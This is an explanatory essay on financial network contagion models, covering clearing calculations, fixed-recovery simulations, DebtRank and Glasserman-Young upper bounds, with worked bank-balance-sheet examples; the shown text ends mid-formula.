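# Network Contagion Models: Usable Numbers or Qualitative Insight?

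## What a contagion model computes and when its output can guide a decision

A network contagion model calculates how the failure of one institution causes losses at others. In banking, the links are mostly loans and derivative contracts, so trouble at a debtor becomes trouble for its creditors. Central banks have run such calculations on their own banking systems since the late 1990s. Research increased greatly after the financial crisis of 2007–08, partly because regulators discovered how little they knew about which firms owed money to which. Engineers use similar models to study blackouts, and the approach may also suit populations of AI agents that depend on one another's work.

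A contagion model usually produces a number, such as the share of a country's banking assets that would be lost if its largest bank failed. How far to trust that number depends on the data and assumptions behind it and on its intended use.

### One failure and its losses

Glasserman and Young's survey *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2016) uses a chain of three firms as an example. Firm A is a mortgage company. Households owe it 100 (in millions of dollars, say), and it owes 95 to bank B. B has no other assets and owes 60 to its depositors and 30 to bank C. C has the 30 that B owes it and 20 in loans to ordinary companies, and it owes its depositors 49.

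Each firm is a node of the network. A firm's exposure to another is the amount it stands to lose if the other fails, so B has an exposure of 95 to A, and C has one of 30 to B. A firm's balance sheet lists what it owns (its assets) and what it owes. The difference is its equity, which is the loss it can absorb before it can no longer pay its debts in full. A and B each have equity of 5, and C has equity of 1. A firm defaults when it fails to pay what it owes, though modellers usually count it as in default as soon as its losses exceed its equity. Leverage is assets divided by equity, which is 20 for A, 19 for B and 50 for C. Because of leverage, a percentage fall in assets causes a larger percentage fall in equity, so a 1 per cent fall in C's assets halves its equity.

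Now suppose households fail to repay 25 of the 100. A's equity covers 5 of that, so A pays B 75 instead of 95. B's equity covers 5 of the missing 20. B divides the remaining shortfall of 15 among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them, so its depositors lose 10 and C loses 5. C's equity covers 1 and its depositors lose the other 4, so the mortgage losses have put all three firms into default.

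The recovery rate is the share of a claim that a creditor gets back after a default. Here B recovers 75 of its 95, a rate of 79 per cent. Actual rates vary widely, as does the time creditors wait. Glasserman and Young cite an estimate that creditors of Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008, recovered 28 per cent. A survey that the Bank for International Settlements published in 2007, Upper's *Using counterfactual simulations to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, reports that 25 years after the German bank Herstatt failed, its creditor banks had recovered 72 per cent. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (Caccioli, Barucca and Kobayashi, 2017) explains that many researchers assume zero recovery to study the worst case, because creditors cannot count on prompt payment. This assumption can decide the result. If each firm pays its creditors whatever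 it has left, mortgage losses must exceed 13 before all three firms in the chain default. With zero recovery, any loss above 5 is enough, because B then loses its whole claim of 95 and C its whole claim of 30.

Losses can also spread without a default. If A has lost 2 and is still solvent, B may decide that its claim of 95 is now worth only 92, because A has become more likely to fail. This mark-to-market loss would already exceed half of B's equity. Something similar brought down the insurer AIG in 2008. AIG had sold banks guarantees on pools of assets that included subprime mortgages. Losses on many of the pools never reached the level at which AIG had to pay out. But as the pools deteriorated, the guarantees became more valuable, and the banks demanded more collateral than AIG could provide.

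A fire sale spreads losses even between firms that have no contract with each other. When a bank has to raise cash quickly and sells assets that few people want to buy, the price drops and every other holder of those assets books a loss.

### The four ingredients

Every estimate of contagion combines a shock, a table of exposures, a spreading rule and a definition of loss. *Leveraging the network* (Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues, 2015) builds a stress-testing framework from nearly the same four modules, so a user can replace one and keep the rest.

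The shock is the initial loss or failure, and it comes from outside the network. In the great majority of the studies that Upper surveyed, researchers assumed the failure of one bank at a time and traced the effects. Fraud can cause such an isolated failure, but most bank failures come from shocks that hit several banks at once and weaken the survivors that must absorb the next loss. Two Austrian studies in the survey drew common shocks at random and found contagion much more likely when banks were already weak. Random draws also give the shocks probabilities, whereas a study that assumes a failure can only estimate the loss if that bank fails.

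The table of exposures has a row for each lender and a column for each borrower. When Upper wrote, supervisors in Italy, Hungary and Mexico collected every loan between banks, so they could fill in each cell. Elsewhere, supervisors often recorded only the large loans. Published balance sheets give a bank's total lending and borrowing but don't name the counterparties, so researchers in those countries have to estimate most of the cells.

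The spreading rule turns one node's trouble into another's loss. The simplest version, which Furfine introduced in a 2003 study of the American market for overnight loans between banks, has three steps:

1. A bank fails by assumption.
2. Any lender fails too if its exposure to that bank, multiplied by the share of the claim that it loses, exceeds its equity.
3. Each surviving lender adds up its losses on all the failed banks, and step 2 repeats until no further bank fails.

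Here the researcher sets the recovery rate in advance. The Eisenberg and Noe clearing model instead calculates what each firm can pay, as in the chain above. DebtRank, a third family, lowers the value of a claim as soon as the debtor's equity falls.

The last ingredient, the definition of loss, can change the answer as much as any of the others. Measured in equity, the first-round loss in the chain is the 5 that A loses directly on its mortgages, and the second-round loss is the further 6 that B and C lose. The amplification factor is the total loss divided by the loss that the same shock would cause without the network links. Glasserman and Young remove the links without changing any firm's equity by replacing each claim on another firm in the network with an outside asset that cannot lose value, and each debt to such a firm with a debt to an outsider. Without the links, the bad mortgages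 still cost A its 5 of equity and cost A's new outside creditor 20, while B and C lose nothing. The amplification factor therefore depends on which losses one counts.

| What counts as loss | With links | Without links | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity of the three firms | 11 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Every fall in the value of any claim, including claims between the firms | 64 | 45 | 1.4 |
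| Losses of shareholders and outside creditors | 25 | 25 | 1.0 |

Each row has its use. A supervisor who worries about how much banks can still lend will care about equity. Glasserman and Young prefer the second row because, they argue, contracts between financial firms have economic value of their own, so damage to them is a real loss. In the third row, the chain only passes the original 25 on to different people. *Rethinking Financial Contagion* (Visentin, Battiston and D'Errico, 2016) shows that the clearing model conserves losses in this way whatever the numbers. An amplification factor is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which losses its author counted.

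Comparing losses with and without the links between institutions also helps to separate contagion from shocks that hit many institutions at once. By the end of the 1980s, hundreds of American savings and loan institutions had failed, at an estimated cost of $160 billion. They had almost no direct exposures to one another, so the amplification factor from those exposures would have been close to 1. They failed together because rising interest rates hurt all of them and because many had lent in the same regional property market.

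### Five grades of output

A model's output can guide a decision when its remaining error is too small to change that decision. Some decisions tolerate much more error than others, so it helps to sort outputs into five grades, from those that need the most accuracy to those that need the least.

The most demanding output is a loss forecast with an error range. A capital requirement in euros needs one, because a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two makes the requirement wrong by the same factor. Producing one requires the probability of the shock and a record of how earlier forecasts compared with events, as well as sound versions of all four ingredients. The German study in Upper's survey illustrates how fragile such figures are. In its worst case, one failure destroyed banks that held about three quarters of the system's assets. Allowing for the guarantees that the state and other banks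 provided at the time reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Upper judges simulations of this kind poorly suited to stress testing or to choosing a policy in mid-crisis, mainly because the banks in them hardly react to anything, whereas a real bank that hears its debtor is failing will try to get its money out.

An upper bound on spillovers takes less data to compute than the actual figure. If the bound is low, it can support a decision not to investigate further, for instance not to spend money on gathering every contract between every pair of firms. In Liberty Street Economics' *How Large Are Default Spillovers in the U.S. Financial System?* (2019), three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York argue that if the largest possible spillover is negligible, little is gained by estimating the actual one. A high bound is much less useful because the actual spillover could be anywhere between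 zero and the bound.

A ranking is enough to choose which bank to supervise most closely. The New York Fed economists ranked American firms at the end of 2016 by the worst-case payment shortfall that each could pass on, and the top of the list consisted almost entirely of bank holding companies. Overstating every bank's effect on the others threefold would not change a ranking, but errors that differ from bank to bank can. Upper notes that in one study only about 6 per cent of American banks held credit derivatives, and that these tended to be large. Exposure data that omit derivatives will therefore misrank the banks that matter most.

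The direction of an effect is a weaker result than a ranking, but it can support a decision for or against a rule when nobody knows the size of the benefit. For example, netting lets two banks that owe each other money settle only the difference. In Upper's survey, it cut the German worst case from 76 per cent of banking assets to less than 10 per cent, made an already small Belgian figure smaller, and had only a small effect in Austria. A legislator could reasonably make netting easier to enforce on that evidence, but could not say how much capital it would save. Even the direction is sometimes hard to determine. Caccioli (2025), in *Understanding Financial Contagion*, describes a model by Gai and Kapadia in which adding links between banks first raises the probability of a system-wide cascade and then lowers it, so the effect of one more link depends on how many there already are.

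The least demanding grade of output is an account of the mechanism, which supports decisions about what to monitor. The AIG episode gives supervisors a reason to record the terms on which a firm's counterparties can demand collateral, whatever the amounts turn out to be. In 2008 the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury had incomplete information about AIG's payment obligations.

### How much do the links add?

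Researchers disagree widely about the size of second-round losses. On one side, Upper concludes from simulations of banking systems in Europe and the United States that contagious defaults are unlikely, though he cannot rule them out and thinks they could destroy a substantial part of a banking system. Glasserman and Young, in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, find that network effects add little to expected losses unless banks differ greatly in size and rely heavily on one another for funding. In a review, Caccioli reports that studies applying Furfine's rule to real interbank data typically find little contagion.

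Battiston and colleagues, who developed DebtRank, take the opposite view. They applied their framework to 183 European banks and found that losses in the later rounds exceeded the first-round loss. They conclude that most stress tests may severely underestimate the danger.

The two sides agree on more than their main results suggest. Battiston and colleagues accept that when only default can spread losses, a single failure almost never causes another, since regulators push banks to keep their largest exposure well below their equity. Glasserman and Young regard a loss of confidence in a bank that has not defaulted as one of the most important channels through which networks amplify losses in practice. The remaining dispute is largely over the spreading rule, meaning whether a lender loses money when its debtor weakens or only when it defaults, and how much. Visentin and colleagues, two of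 whom also worked on the DebtRank framework, acknowledge that banks do not mark plain interbank loans to market, but assume that they do in order to have a benchmark.

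## Default cascades and the clearing calculation

The clearing model in Eisenberg and Noe's *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2001) is a standard way to calculate losses when lenders lose money only through defaults. It assumes that a group of firms settle all their debts to one another at the same moment. How much each firm can pay depends on what its debtors pay it, and their payments may depend in turn on what that firm pays them. The model finds a set of payments that is consistent across all the firms.

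### The clearing condition

For each bank i, the payments must satisfy

pᵢ = min( Lᵢ , cᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ pⱼ )

Here pᵢ is the total bank i pays, and Lᵢ is the total it owes to other banks and to outsiders such as depositors. Its outside assets, such as mortgages and company loans, are worth cᵢ after the shock. The fraction of bank j's debts owed to bank i is aⱼᵢ, so i receives aⱼᵢ pⱼ from j, and Σⱼ adds up these receipts over all the other banks. Each bank pays what it owes or what it has, whichever is less.

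The formula uses three rules. Shareholders have limited liability, so a bank never pays more than it has. Creditors come before shareholders, so a bank that cannot pay in full pays out everything it has. A defaulting bank pays all its creditors the same fraction of what it owes them.

Solving the condition takes a few steps:

1. Assume that every bank pays in full, and work out what each bank would then have.
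2. Find the banks that have less than they owe. These are in default.
3. Cut the payments of each defaulting bank to what it has, and divide them among its creditors in proportion to their claims. If defaulting banks owe one another money, solve for their payments together.
4. Work out what the remaining banks now have. If any of them falls short, add it to the defaulting banks and go back to step 3. Otherwise stop.

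Payments can only fall from one round to the next, so a bank that defaults stays in default, and each repetition must add at least one more default. The procedure therefore ends after at most as many rounds as there are banks. Upper (2011), in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, an updated version of his 2007 survey, points out that the rounds are only a computational device. They do not represent days or weeks, since all defaults in the model happen at once.

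Eisenberg and Noe proved that some set of payments always satisfies the condition, and that there is only one such set if the system meets a mild requirement. Without the requirement, there can be more than one. Suppose that two firms have no outside assets and owe each other 10. The condition holds if each pays 10, because each then receives the 10 it needs, but it also holds if neither pays anything. Eisenberg and Noe exclude such cases by requiring that the trail of debts from any firm include at least one firm with outside assets. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems: Properties of Equilibria* (2022) drops the requirement. It adopts the convention that firms pay nothing when there is no outside money to start the payments, and proves that every system then has exactly one solution. Two researchers who start from the same balance sheets and the same shock must therefore arrive at the same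 losses.

### Five banks and a shock of 80

Glasserman and Young use a network of five banks as an example. A large bank at the centre owes money to four smaller banks, which owe nothing to it or to one another.

| | Outside assets | Claim on the centre | Debts to outsiders | Debts to banks | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 150 | none | 100 | 40 (10 to each outer bank) | 10 |
| Each outer bank | 50 | 10 | 55 | none | 5 |

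Suppose the centre's outside assets lose 80 of their value. The first round assumes that every bank is paid in full. The centre has 70 and owes 140, so it defaults, while each outer bank would have 60 and owes 55. In the second round, the centre pays half of each debt, which gives its outside creditors 50 and each outer bank 5. Each outer bank now has 55, exactly what it owes. It has lost all its equity but can still pay in full, so the calculation stops with one default.

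The centre's shareholders lose 10, the outer banks' shareholders lose 5 each (20 in total), and the centre's outside creditors lose 50. These people outside the banks end up bearing the full shock of 80.

Visentin and colleagues' finding that the clearing model always conserves losses follows from simple bookkeeping. After clearing, everything a bank has goes to its creditors or stays with its shareholders, so for each bank

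outside assets + receipts from banks = payments to banks + payments to outsiders + remaining equity

In the sum of these equations over all the banks, each payment between two banks appears once on each side and cancels out. Total outside assets therefore equal the payments to outsiders plus the remaining equity. If outside assets fall by 80, outsiders and shareholders together must lose 80.

The links therefore only change who bears the loss. If the centre had owed the 40 to outsiders instead, outsiders would have lost 70 and the outer banks nothing. With the links, the outer banks' shareholders bear 20 of that 70. A supervisor who counts only bank equity would see severe contagion, because the banks lose 30 of equity with the links and 10 without them, an amplification factor of 3.

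The division of losses also depends on who gets paid first. As Glasserman and Young note, the original model gives all debts equal priority. If the centre had to pay its outside creditors before the banks, those creditors would take the whole remaining 70. Each of the four outer banks would then lose 10, twice its equity, and default. The number of defaults would rise from one to five, though the final holders would still lose 80 between them. Upper complains that most researchers never checked which rule applied in the country they were studying. German supervisors told him that some loans between banks rank below ordinary deposits there and others do not.

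Losses are not conserved when default itself destroys value. Suppose legal fees and delays consume 14 of the centre's remaining 70. It can then pay only 40 per cent of what it owes, so each outer bank receives 4, has 54 and defaults on its debt of 55. The final holders lose 94, which is 14 more than the shock. Upper reports that when Elsinger, Lehar and Summer added bankruptcy costs to a model of the Austrian banks, costs below 10 per cent made almost no difference, but higher costs made contagion much more frequent and more severe. This threshold may exist because, as in the five-bank network, extra losses cause no further defaults until they exceed the creditors' equity.

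### Fixing the recovery rate in advance

Most researchers who simulate real banking systems choose a recovery rate instead of solving the clearing condition. Of the 16 studies listed in Upper's 2011 article, 13 do this, using Furfine's method.

In the five-bank network, that choice determines whether the outer banks survive. If the centre fails and the researcher assumes that lenders lose 40 per cent, each outer bank loses 4 and survives. At 60 per cent, each loses 6 and all four fail. Under the clearing model, the centre's creditors lose 10 per cent of their claims after a shock of 24 and 50 per cent after a shock of 80.

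Furfine's method also misses a feedback that appears when banks owe money to each other. Suppose bank X has outside assets of 25 and owes 20 to bank Y and 20 to outsiders. Y has outside assets of 15 and owes 20 to X and 10 to outsiders. Each has equity of 5. If X's outside assets lose 20, X can pay 62.5 per cent of its debts as long as Y pays in full. At that rate Y loses 7.5 on its claim and defaults too. Y's default reduces what X receives, which reduces what X can pay Y, and so on. In the clearing calculation, X ends up paying 56.25 per cent of its debts and Y 87.5 per cent. Under Furfine's method, X's recovery rate would stay at the value the researcher chose, however many of X's debtors later failed.

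Upper doubts that everyone who uses the method has noticed this. Still, a fixed rate is more practical, because to calculate recoveries a researcher must know or assume which loans have collateral, what a failed bank's assets will fetch and how long creditors will wait. Most studies with a fixed rate repeat the simulation for a wide range of rates, which at least shows how much the results depend on the rate.

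Losses vary widely around any single rate, however. In the Austrian simulations, the median loss was 35 per cent of the claim, but a tenth of the losses were 7 per cent or less and a tenth were total. Degryse and Nguyen found that ignoring such variation led them to underestimate contagion in Belgium. Upper is unsure how general their finding is, but thinks recoveries are worth calculating despite the extra assumptions.

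### Simulations of national banking systems

The 16 studies cover 13 countries. In most, the researcher simulates the failure of each bank in turn, at many loss rates, and records the share of the system's assets held by the banks that fail as a result, excluding the first bank. The largest share is the worst case.

| Banking system | What fails first | Worst case, share of banking assets |
|---|---|---|
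| Germany, ignoring guarantees | One bank | 76% |
| Germany, with state and mutual guarantees | One bank | 15% |
| Netherlands | All non-Dutch European banks, treated as one | About 75% |
| Netherlands | One Dutch bank | 7% |
| Belgium | One bank | 20% |
| Italy | One bank | 16% |
| United Kingdom | One bank | 16% |
| Austria | Whichever banks a random common shock brings down | 37% |

Upper gives both results near 75 per cent a probability of zero, because the German guarantees existed at the time and the Dutch figure requires the rest of Europe's banks to fail together as if they were one institution. He still considers losses of 15 to 20 per cent substantial, especially since most of the surviving banks would have lost much of their equity.

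Other studies found little contagion. In one Swedish simulation, none of the four major banks failed after a major debtor did, although one lost all its core capital through foreign exchange settlement. Studies of Hungary and Switzerland also found little danger. Danish and American studies had similar results, but they covered only overnight loans, a small part of what banks lend to one another. In Mexico, the failure of certain small banks could bring down other small banks, but never a large one.

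Differences in method account for some of this variation, as the two Swedish studies show. Frisell and colleagues used the same kind of supervisory data on the same four banks as the other study, but drew shocks that could hit several banks together. When they assumed that lenders lose 40 per cent, contagion followed about half of major-bank failures. Upper found no clear pattern across the whole set of studies. Some of the highest figures come from studies that had to estimate who lent to whom, but researchers with reported exposures also found severe contagion in Belgium and Italy.

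When Upper calls contagion through interbank loans unlikely, he means that it occurs in few of the simulated scenarios, but that share is not a probability. The few studies that draw shocks at random come closer to estimating a probability. In Elsinger, Lehar and Summer's simulations, defaults caused by other banks' defaults were rare compared with defaults caused by losses on ordinary lending. In their British study, modelling how banks' market values move together mattered more than modelling the loans between them.

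A cascade of missed payments can be far larger than a cascade of insolvencies. Müller simulated what would happen if every Swiss bank called in all its loans to other banks at once. Every bank was solvent at the start, but about a fifth, holding just over half of the system's assets, lacked the cash or easily sold securities to repay immediately. Their defaults left other banks short of cash, until banks with almost 90 per cent of Swiss banking assets could not pay on time. Banks with just under 5 per cent of the assets became insolvent. A simulation that checks only whether losses exceed equity would have counted only the insolvencies.

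### Weaknesses in the assumptions

Upper's 2011 article lists 19 sources of bias in these studies. Researchers understate contagion when they leave out bankruptcy costs, derivatives or foreign banks, or assume that a failed bank can sell its assets at book value. They overstate it when they ignore netting, guarantees and the likelihood of a government rescue. Because these errors work in opposite directions, Upper cannot tell whether the simulations overstate or understate contagion overall.

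Upper knows of no bank that failed because of losses on loans to other banks, though Herstatt's collapse in 1974 came close to causing one. Either this kind of contagion does not matter or governments have prevented it. The second explanation is plausible, since almost three quarters of the 104 bank failures in one study involved a bailout. With so few cases of contagion to compare against, the usual measures of forecast error are of little use. Upper instead looks at robustness, meaning whether a result holds when the data or method changes. Estimates of the rough size of contagion are generally robust to a change of data. Fewer studies have tested a change of method, and Upper found little published evidence on whether the list of dangerous banks stays the same. In his own work on Germany, some banks appeared on the list however he specified the model.

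Upper considers two faults more serious than the rest. One is the habit of starting with a single failure among otherwise healthy banks. In the five-bank network, a shock to the centre must exceed 80 to bring down all four outer banks if they are healthy, but only 38 if each has already lost 3 on its own loans and has equity of 2 left. He was surprised that none of the researchers who simulated single failures explained that choice in any detail.

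The other fault is that the simulated banks do not react to trouble at their debtors, which is realistic only if the first failure comes as a complete surprise. Lehman's failure did not, since the cost of insuring its debt had been rising for months before September 2008. Lenders became increasingly reluctant to fund it, which finally brought it down. Removing the loans that a creditor could call in quickly is not enough to fix this. Degryse and Nguyen got similar results when they kept only Belgian loans with at least eight days to run, but Müller's simulation shows that calling in loans can itself cause defaults.

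Upper doubts that even the best simulation available in 2008 would have predicted what followed Lehman's bankruptcy. No major institution failed because of its direct exposures to Lehman, although government support may explain that. The losses instead set off a run on money market funds, which take in savers' cash and lend it for short periods. None of the models included such funds. Upper thinks a modeller could have added them, but that hardly anyone would have thought to without hindsight.

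## Upper limits on how much a network can add to losses

The simulations that Upper surveyed need a table of exposures, which few countries collect in full, and most of them assume a failure without giving it a probability. In *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, Glasserman and Young calculate an upper limit on how much the links between banks can add to losses, using only a few totals from each bank's balance sheet and a broad assumption about shocks.

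Their benchmark is the unlinked system described earlier, in which the same banks have the same equity but no claims on one another. Both systems face the same random shocks to outside assets, and in the linked system losses spread according to the clearing model. They compare the two systems' probability of default and expected loss, which is the probability-weighted average loss over all possible shocks.

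### The contagion index

Glasserman and Young summarise the danger that each bank poses to the others in one number:

contagion index = equity × β × (λ − 1)

Here β is the bank's financial connectivity, the share of its debts that it owes to other financial institutions. λ is a measure of leverage, the bank's outside assets divided by its equity.

Equity × (λ − 1) equals outside assets minus equity, the most that a shock to those assets could cost the bank's creditors. Multiplying by β gives the most that could fall on other banks. In the five-bank network, the centre has outside assets of 150, equity of 10 and debt of 140, of which it owes 40 to banks. Its index is therefore 10 × 2/7 × 14 = 40.

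If a group of banks has more equity than the index of a failing bank, that failure cannot bring down the whole group, however the banks are linked. Passing the loss through intermediaries doesn't increase it, because their shareholders and outside creditors absorb some of it. The four outer banks have 20 of equity between them, which is low enough for the centre to bring them all down. By the same argument, the smallest shock that could do so is the centre's equity plus the group's equity divided by β, or 10 + 20 ÷ (2/7) = 80, which matches the threshold from the clearing calculation.

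For the 50 largest banks in the European Banking Authority's 2011 stress test, λ averaged 24.9 and β averaged 14.9 per cent. The contagion index averaged 3.2 times a bank's own equity, so a typical bank could not cause a group of banks to fail if their combined equity was more than 3.2 times its own.

The index's ranking of banks also differs from their ranking by size. BNP Paribas had the most assets in the sample, but its index works out at about €86 billion, compared with about €174 billion for Deutsche Bank and €186 billion for HSBC, because each of those two had more than twice its connectivity.

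These figures depend on a guess about β, because the stress test gave each bank's claims on other banks but not its debts to them. Glasserman and Young assumed the two were equal.

### When contagion is weak

Contagion from one bank to a group is "weak" if the group is more likely to fail through separate shocks to its members' own assets than through losses passed on by that bank. In both cases the first bank also fails. This definition is relative, so weak contagion could still be frequent or costly.

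Glasserman and Young prove that contagion is weak if the group's average equity, multiplied by the harmonic mean of its members' λ, is at least as large as the first bank's contagion index. The harmonic mean is an average that gives more weight to low values. The product is a weighted average of the group's outside assets, so the test compares the size of the banks at risk with the loss that could reach them. For the outer banks, the product is 5 × 10 = 50, which exceeds the centre's index of 40, so contagion is weak.

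A bank's contagion index cannot exceed its own outside assets. If all banks have the same amount of outside assets, contagion is therefore weak from any bank to any group of banks, whatever the network's structure. The danger comes from a large bank with many small creditors.

The proof assumes that shocks are independent and that every bank's percentage loss follows the same distribution, from a flexible family called beta distributions. Assuming independence makes contagion more likely relative to direct failure, because common shocks would make simultaneous direct failures more likely. If every loss from 0 to 100 per cent were equally likely, there would be a 47 per cent chance that the centre brings down all four outer banks and a 61 per cent chance that all five banks fail through their own losses. Under a more realistic beta distribution, in which large losses are rare, direct failure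 is more than 200 times as likely as contagion.

Bankruptcy costs can reverse the comparison. If each euro of payment shortfall destroys a further 50 cents, a shock of 57 to the centre is enough to make the outer banks fail, and contagion becomes slightly more likely than direct failure. The result also depends on all creditors having equal priority. If the centre had to pay its outside creditors first, any shock above 30 would be enough, even without bankruptcy costs.

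In the European data, Glasserman and Young asked whether the failure of each of the five largest banks would make pairs of banks adjacent in the size ranking fail too. Contagion was weak in most cases, and some of these results would hold even if the guess about β were far off. Contagion from BNP Paribas to Deutsche Bank and HSBC, for example, would stop being weak only if BNP Paribas's β were about 86 per cent instead of 4.6 per cent.

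The exceptions were pairs of much smaller banks. When the first failure was at Deutsche Bank or HSBC, contagion was more likely than direct failure for many of these pairs, though the odds favoured it by at most about 6 per cent if all percentage losses are equally likely. Glasserman and Young call that distribution conservative, but this is true only where direct failure is already more likely than contagion. The distribution closest to the one in bank capital rules raises the odds to roughly the twentieth power, so odds of 1.06 to 1 in favour of contagion become about 3 to 1.

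### Bounding the expected loss

The second theorem limits the ratio of expected losses with and without links:

expected loss with links ÷ expected loss without links ≤ 1 + Σδc / ((1 − β⁺)Σc)

For each bank, c is its outside assets before the shock and δ is the probability that its own shock exhausts its equity. Σ sums over all banks, so Σδc / Σc is the average failure probability weighted by outside assets. β⁺ is the highest financial connectivity of any bank.

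The derivation has five steps:

1. Split each bank's shock into the part that its equity absorbs and the overflow, which becomes unpaid debt.
2. Follow one euro of overflow. At most β⁺ of it falls on other banks. Even if they have no equity left and pass on all of it, at most β⁺ × β⁺ falls on banks in the next round, and so on. Total unpaid debt is therefore at most 1 + β⁺ + (β⁺)² + …, which equals 1 / (1 − β⁺).
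3. Limit the average overflow at each bank to δ times its average shock. This requires a shock distribution with an "increasing failure rate", such as the normal or exponential. With such a distribution, once a loss has used up a bank's equity, the further loss to expect is no larger than the loss expected at the start.
4. Replace each bank's average shock by its outside assets. This works because all banks face the same distribution of percentage losses, so average shocks are proportional to outside assets.
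5. Add up over all banks and divide by the expected loss without links, which is the sum of the average shocks.

Unlike the test for weak contagion, this theorem allows for shocks that hit many banks together. In the European data β⁺ is 0.43, the value for the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia. If no bank's δ exceeds 1 per cent, the limit is 1 + 0.01 / (1 − 0.43), so links between banks add at most 1.75 per cent to expected losses.

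Glasserman and Young repeat the calculation with bankruptcy costs of 50 cents per euro of shortfall and report a limit of 4.2 per cent. The printed formula in their December 2013 draft, which replaces 1 − β⁺ with 1 − 1.5β⁺, gives 2.8 per cent. The formula seems to omit a factor of 1.5, because bankruptcy costs raise each bank's own shortfall by half before any losses spread. Including that factor gives 4.2 per cent, so the reported figure is probably right and the formula misprinted. Both figures are small, but there is no limit once 1.5β⁺ reaches 1, at a connectivity of 0.67.

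The draft also uses two definitions of loss. The first is the shocks plus all unpaid debts, as in the second row of the table for the three-firm chain, which gives 64 with links and 45 without. The proof counts the overflow only as unpaid debt, not also as part of the shock, which gives 44 with links and 25 without. This raises the chain's amplification factor from 1.4 to 1.8.

The theorem holds under both definitions, but its limit can be lowered. Step 5 counts the whole shock, including the overflow, and then adds the overflow again as unpaid debt. If β⁺ is zero, for example, no bank owes another anything, so the true ratio is 1, but the formula gives 1 + δ when every bank has the same δ. Removing the double counting multiplies the limit on the extra loss by β⁺, which reduces the European limit from 1.75 per cent to 0.75 per cent.

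### How far the limit moves

The European result depends heavily on its inputs:

| Highest connectivity β⁺ | Failure probability δ, all banks | Limit on extra expected loss | Limit without double counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 1% | 1.75% | 0.75% |
| 0.43 | 10% | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 100% | 90% |

Because the formula uses only the highest β, a single small bank that borrows almost entirely from other banks can raise the limit for the whole system. The limit would then be a poor guide to the actual losses.

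Duarte and Jones (2017), in *Empirical Network Contagion for U.S. Financial Institutions*, calculated the limit for American bank holding companies, broker-dealers and insurers from 2002 to 2016, using default probabilities from the credit rating group Moody's. The limit was negligible from 2002 to 2007, reached 25 per cent in the first quarter of 2009 and returned to its pre-crisis level by 2015. It depended on both default probabilities and connectivity between firms. Default probabilities jumped in 2008, but firms also cut their exposures to one another, which held the limit down. In early 2009 default probabilities and connectivity rose together.

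Glasserman and Young had suggested that contagion was even less likely in the United States than in Europe, since American commercial banks had about half the leverage. Duarte and Jones attribute their higher figure of 25 per cent mainly to higher default probabilities and partly to higher connectivity. That figure is only an upper limit, and the double counting inflates it. Even so, it means the low European figure cannot be used as reassurance about the worst months of a crisis.

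The American estimate's coverage of the financial system is also unclear. Liberty Street Economics put it at about 85 per cent of US financial assets, while the October 2019 revision by Duarte and Jones gives 35 per cent. This matters because a debt to a firm outside the sample can count as a debt to an outsider, which lowers measured connectivity.

### Average losses and losses in a crisis

Links between banks can add little to average losses but a lot to losses in a bad year. Suppose banks lose an average of €10 billion a year on outside assets. A limit of 1.75 per cent lets the links add up to €175 million a year on average. If network losses occur in only one year in a hundred, they could reach €17.5 billion in that year. If direct losses that year were €50 billion, the links would have added 35 per cent without breaching the limit.

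A supervisor who cares about a particular crisis needs a limit for a given shock. Visentin and colleagues derive one for second-round equity losses in the clearing model, and it doesn't require knowing what each bank finally pays. The limit follows from the conservation of losses. When a shock exceeds a bank's equity, its outside creditors must bear at least their share of the overflow, so at most the fraction β can fall on other banks' shareholders. In the five-bank network, a shock of 80 leaves an overflow of 70, and 2/7 of that is 20, exactly what the outer banks lose. If Deutsche Bank had lost twice its 2010 equity, the same reasoning would limit other banks' equity losses to about €3 billion, a twentieth of Deutsche Bank's own loss.

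This limit is tight for one failing bank but still assumes a particular shock. *Worst-Case Contagion in Financial Networks* (2026) presents a method that searches for the most damaging shock of each size. In its version of the clearing model, banks hold some of the same assets, so one fall in prices can weaken many of them together. Up to a certain size of price movement, the method calculates the worst-case loss exactly, and each further step in the shock adds at least as much loss as the previous one. Beyond that size, it gives exact answers for small networks and upper and lower limits for larger ones. The method needs no probabilities, but the user must supply the debts between banks and their holdings of the common assets, the kind of data Glasserman and Young wanted to do without.

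### Large shocks and falling confidence

Step 3 of the derivation excludes heavy-tailed shocks, for which a loss that is already large is likely to grow much larger. If the probability of exceeding a given loss falls roughly as the inverse square of its size, and a bank's equity runs out 1 per cent of the time, roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its expected loss lies beyond its equity, depending on how the smaller losses are distributed. Under the theorem's assumptions, that share is at most 1 per cent. With such shocks, the European limit would rise five- to tenfold, to between 9 and 17.5 per cent.

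Heavy tails also affect the comparison behind weak contagion. Glasserman and Young show that, with independent heavy-tailed shocks, a group of banks is more likely to fail because of one enormous loss than because of several separate ones, provided that the banks have enough equity. They prove the opposite for one common type of heavy-tailed shock when the shocks tend to be large together. Since bank losses tend to coincide in a crisis, the weak-contagion result is probably more reliable than the limit on expected loss.

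Neither theorem includes mark-to-market losses, which Glasserman and Young think matter considerably more than defaults passed from bank to bank. They cite an estimate by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, that about two thirds of losses from weakened counterparties in 2007–09 came from falling valuations and the rest from defaults.

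## Why rival models disagree on the same exposure data

The clearing model and DebtRank can produce very different loss estimates from the same balance sheets and shock. Most of the gap comes from how each values a claim on a bank that has lost part of its equity but can still pay its debts.

### The DebtRank rule

Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015) derived a fuller version of the 2012 DebtRank model from banks' balance sheets. They assume that when a bank loses some percentage of its equity, every bank that has lent to it marks down the loan by the same percentage. The markdown reduces the lender's own equity, so the lender's creditors mark down their loans in turn. Debts stay at face value, because a borrower owes the full amount whatever happens to its lender. A claim on a bank with no equity left becomes worthless.

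For each bank i, the share of equity lost by the next round is

hᵢ(t+1) = min( 1 , hᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Λᵢⱼ [ hⱼ(t) − hⱼ(t−1) ] )

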